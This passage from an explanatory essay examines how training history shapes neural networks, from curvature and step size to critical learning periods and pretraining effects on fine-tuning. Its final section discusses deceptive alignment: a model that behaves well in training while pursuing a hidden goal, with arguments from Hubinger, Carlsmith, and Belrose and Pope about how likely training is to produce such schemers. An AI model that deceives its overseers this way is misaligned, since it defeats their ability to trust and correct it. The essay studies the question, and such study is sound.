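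Cohen, Damian and colleagues found the same in a real network. Below the threshold, the original loss already predicted the path accurately, and the modified loss did slightly better. At the edge of stability, neither loss predicted it accurately. The derivation also requires a smooth loss. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), which obtains the same formula, notes that this kind of analysis assumes the function is very smooth around the current weights. Barrett and Dherin's digit-recognition networks used ReLU units, so their loss does not strictly meet this requirement.

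In those networks, larger steps went with gentler slopes and higher accuracy on new digits. But Barrett and Dherin compared each network at its most accurate point, where the losses may have differed, and larger steps also lower the stability threshold. To isolate the effect of their term, they added it to the loss of an image-recognition network as an explicit penalty and reported an accuracy gain of more than 12 per cent. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues added such a penalty at a step size of 0.01, the curvature levelled off at about 78 instead of 200. The penalty makes the weights oscillate at a lower curvature, so the oscillation may explain some of the accuracy gain.

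Researchers still use the modified loss, and *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends it to networks that process connected data. The central flow instead amounts to lowering the original loss while staying out of regions where the curvature exceeds 2/*s*. Unlike the modified loss, it excludes the minimum with curvature 50, because it imposes a limit instead of adding a penalty that vanishes at zero loss.

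### Comparison with internal selection

The 2018 escape experiments resemble internal selection, in which an embryo dies because its parts do not work together. A run starts at a zero-loss solution and leaves because of how the loss responds to small changes in the weights there, even though no other solution has a lower loss. If a solution never appears among finished networks, a researcher can test whether training could stay at it by starting a run there, disturbing it slightly, and seeing whether it leaves. If the run stays, ordinary runs evidently end up elsewhere for another reason.

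Ordinary training is less like internal selection. The curvature usually rises gradually to the threshold, and oscillation then keeps it from rising much further. Such a run never reaches the sharper minima, so their absence is more like the result of a generative constraint, a limit on which forms arise.

Wallace Arthur's test for internal selection was whether a difference in fitness stays much the same across environments. A fly embryo without the Bithorax genes, for example, presumably dies in any surroundings. The stability of a solution in training, by contrast, depends heavily on the training data, which is probably the closest thing here to an environment. A network with weights 1 and 3 still computes the same function with zero loss if the training example is replaced with one that requires an output of 9 for the input 3. But the largest curvature rises from 10 to 90, so training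 with a step size of 0.05 can no longer stay at this solution. Stability also depends on the optimizer's settings. Reducing the step size to 0.03 raises the threshold to about 67, which makes the minimum with curvature 50 stable.

A run also differs from a population in that it has one set of weights at a time and no offspring. The run continues after the weights leave a minimum, whereas an embryo that dies stops developing. The weights that started next to the minimum with curvature 50, for example, later settled at a flatter one. If an engineer trained many networks and discarded those whose weights grew without limit, this would be selection among runs, but the surviving networks still would not reproduce.

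## How the starting point limits what training reaches

A minimum that is too sharp for the step size is unstable wherever a run starts, but other limits depend on the starting point. For example, suppose the network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* has to output 1 for the input 1. With the loss ½(*ab* − 1)², every pair with *ab* = 1 has zero loss.

### A quantity that training leaves unchanged

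If the steps are so small that training is practically continuous, *a* changes at the rate −(*ab* − 1)*b* and *b* at the rate −(*ab* − 1)*a*. The square of each weight changes at twice the weight times its rate of change, which is −2(*ab* − 1)*ab* for both. The two squares therefore rise or fall by the same amount, and *a*² − *b*² keeps its starting value throughout training.

| Start | *a*² − *b*² | End | Output for input 1 |
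|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first three runs end with the same function, so in these runs the starting point limits the final weights but not the network's behaviour. In the last run, both weights shrink to zero and the network never learns the task, although its architecture can solve it. This happens only if the starting weights balance exactly. From (0.1, −0.09), the weights pass close to (0, 0) and then continue to a solution near (1, 1).

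The rule that *a*² − *b*² stays fixed during training holds for every run of this network, much like a universal constraint. The fixed value depends on where a run starts, much as a local constraint depends on ancestry. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) traced such rules to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss the same, such as doubling *a* and halving *b*. In a larger network, doubling all the weights leading into a ReLU unit, including its bias, and halving those leading out also leaves the loss the same. Under continuous gradient descent, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights therefore stays fixed, whatever the training data. Each unit has many weights but only one such fixed quantity, so most changes remain possible.

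Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, breaks the rule. With a decay strength of 0.01 and a step size of 0.05, *a*² − *b*² halves about every 700 steps, and runs from (2, 0) and (0.1, 0.1) both end near (0.995, 0.995). Large steps also break the rule. When the output is wrong by *r*, one step of size *s* multiplies *a*² − *b*² by 1 − *s*²*r*². In a run from (2, 0) with a step size of 0.05, *a*² − *b*² falls by less than 1 per cent before the run settles. With a step size of 0.5, it falls from 4 to about 1.7, and the run ends near (1.46, 0.68).

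Kunin and colleagues derived formulas for these effects and tested them on VGG-16, an image-recognition network. The measurements matched the formulas almost exactly, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the formula for the differences between layers includes the sizes of the gradients, which the team had to measure as the network trained, so nobody could have calculated those curves from the starting weights alone.

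Two networks that compute the same function can also respond differently to further training, and no test of their outputs beforehand can reveal the difference. If the target for the small network changes from 1 to 2, its output begins to rise at a rate proportional to *a*² + *b*². This sum is 2 at (1, 1) and about 4.5 at (2.06, 0.49), so the second network at first learns the new task more than twice as fast.

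In a network with more than one path from input to output, the starting values can also change the final function. For example, the earlier network, which has to output 5 for the inputs 1 and 2, can store each of its two weights as a product of two numbers. If all four numbers start at 0.01, training ends with weights of about 0.02 and 2.49, and the network outputs about 2.5 for the new inputs 2 and 1. If the first number in each product starts at 10 and the second at 0, the weights end close to 1 and 2, and the output for the new inputs is about 4. Both networks start with outputs close to 0 and are trained with the same data, loss and optimizer.

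### Early training in image networks

Researchers can test whether history affects behaviour in larger networks by changing early training and keeping the rest the same. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, modelled their experiment on cataracts in infancy, which can permanently weaken a child's sight. They trained a network first on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs, or passes through the training images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as in a network trained only on sharp images. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began much later.

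Upside-down images and shuffled labels did no lasting harm, and pure noise did less harm than blur. The team's explanation is that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail. They also claimed that no amount of further training would repair the damage, though they allowed only 160 epochs. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports similar effects in networks that, like the one with weights *a* and *b*, only multiply and add. The effects depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

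Blur may leave a network with a higher training loss, so its poor results may not show that history selects among equally good solutions. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) gives better evidence, because its networks reached similar final training losses. Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers, on half of their training images until it stopped improving, and then on all of them. They compared it with a network trained on all the images from a random start. With the Adam optimizer, the network trained in two stages got 74.4 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images right, and the other got 78.0 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the scores were 35.0 and 41.4 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, they were almost equal.

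Earlier training hardly affected logistic regression, a one-layer model with a convex loss, so different starts lead towards the same solution. In the ResNet, even a few epochs on half the images lowered the final test accuracy. Larger steps or smaller batches could close this gap, but the final weights then had little correlation with those from the first stage, and training took about as long as from a random start. Ash and Adams closed the gap with less training by shrinking the old weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before continuing.

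Over many tasks, the damage can build up. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell apart two classes of photographs, then another two, and so on. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of new images correctly in early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as badly as a linear model, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder. The team also trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at each stage. By the end, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

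A fresh network with the same architecture did better on the same images, so the architecture can't have been the obstacle. Many units in the old network had become almost permanently inactive. A penalty on large weights preserved the ability to learn in many cases, and so did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to new random values. A network's history therefore strongly biases what it can learn under ordinary training, but doesn't set an absolute limit.

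Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked when chance stops affecting where a training run ends. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images in a different random order. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two trained copies. When they made the copies at the very start, the error along the line usually rose to the level of random guessing. When they made them after 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20, or 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50, the error hardly rose. This was still true when they gave the later copies a full training schedule, so the result wasn't due to those copies having less time to drift apart.

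Early training therefore determines which region of weight space a run ends in, but networks in different regions can behave the same way. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, even though the network outputs zero at (0, 0), the point halfway between them.

### What pretraining leaves behind in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, versions with more pretraining always performed better. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored up to 3 per cent lower on a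 test of that skill than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

These versions came from a single run whose step size was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of text. The team therefore pretrained small models of their own and reduced the step size to zero in each. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with longer pretraining deteriorated more. Longer pretraining seems to make models more sensitive to changes in their weights, which would explain the earlier result. The team did not see the decline in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

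The optimizer's settings during pretraining can also affect later learning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay. For two of the smaller models, a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest loss after pretraining, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. For the largest model, 1.0 was best on both measures.

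Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closest to the case of two networks that compute the same function but learn differently. They made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo-2-1B model and trained each on a different kind of text for 500 million more tokens, about 1 per cent of what the model had already seen. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. The same fine-tuning on example answers then taught all six to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the six scored within about one point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability.

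The team then trained every copy on the same pairs of answers to prefer the better answer in each pair. The web-text copy's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points, while the safety-text copy's fell by only 24.0. The smaller drop appeared only when the safety text came last in pretraining. It also appeared in a second family of models and with a different training method.

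The effect may be small in commercial models. It almost vanished when the extra text made up only a few hundredths of a per cent of earlier training, and 500 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of 4 trillion. The copies may also have differed after the first fine-tuning in ways the tests missed. In other work, the effects of order depended on the skill and the size of the model. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), starting with text that used more varied verbs improved accuracy on one grammar test by about 9 points on average, but did not help the largest model, which had 410 million weights.

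Training history can also leave a trace in a model without an obvious effect on its behaviour. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned on six datasets in turn. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could distinguish material in the first dataset from material in the last with about 85 per cent accuracy.

### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applies the question of history to the possible danger of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model pursues a goal other than the intended one, and behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will help it later. Nobody could tell it from a model that really has the intended goal by its behaviour in training alone, so which one training produces depends on what training favours besides good behaviour.

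Hubinger contrasts high and low path dependence. If path dependence is high, different training runs can end at very different models, so a forecaster has to study the steps that lead to each kind of model, including the number of steps and how much each improves performance. If it is low, similar training processes end at essentially the same simple solution, so the forecaster can ask which solution is simplest. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but thinks both are plausible, with a continuum between them.

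His evidence for high path dependence includes a study in which researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data, and some copies performed very differently from others on new kinds of examples. For low path dependence, he cites networks that do badly on arithmetic for a long time and then settle on an exact method. He also cites the finding by Mingard's team that trained networks resemble random ones that fit the data. Peleg and Hein's experiments weaken this last piece of evidence, because better starting weights gave gradient descent a clear advantage over random search.

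Hubinger defines low path dependence in terms of similar training processes, so repeated runs that differ only by chance, like those with BERT, test it more directly than experiments that change the early data. The effects of chance and early data can differ in size. When Lu and colleagues repeated the later stages of training with three random seeds, the overall loss of refusal typically varied by less than a point, but changing the text used at the end of pretraining altered it by about eight. They did not repeat pretraining. The evidence supports a position between Hubinger's extremes, in which history often affects how well a network handles new cases and how it responds to further training. It doesn't show whether history affects a model's goals, because these experiments measured accuracy, loss and refusals.

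Others have tried to forecast deception by counting possible models. Joe Carlsmith argued that many different goals could lead a model to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific ones, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to these sums, and nearly all of them fail on new ones, yet trained networks do generalise. They conclude that a larger number of possible solutions of one kind is no reason to expect training to produce that kind, and they put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously scheme at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

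Hubinger and others replied in the comments that the argument should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so under this count networks should generalise, and its defenders think it still favours unintended goals. A critic asked what the counting adds once simplicity supplies the probabilities. As in the biologists' dispute over bias, part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Belrose and Pope's example is strong evidence against treating all functions as equally likely, but it doesn't refute the argument from counting weight settings. It also doesn't support their figure of 0.1 per cent, because a network can add new numbers correctly whether or not a more capable model would scheme.

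How likely training is to reach each kind of solution depends on where it starts, not only on how many solutions of that kind exist. The network with weights *a* and *b* has infinitely many zero-loss solutions, but continuous training from (2, 0) can reach only one of them. To calculate the probabilities, we need to know how likely each starting point is and where training leads from it.
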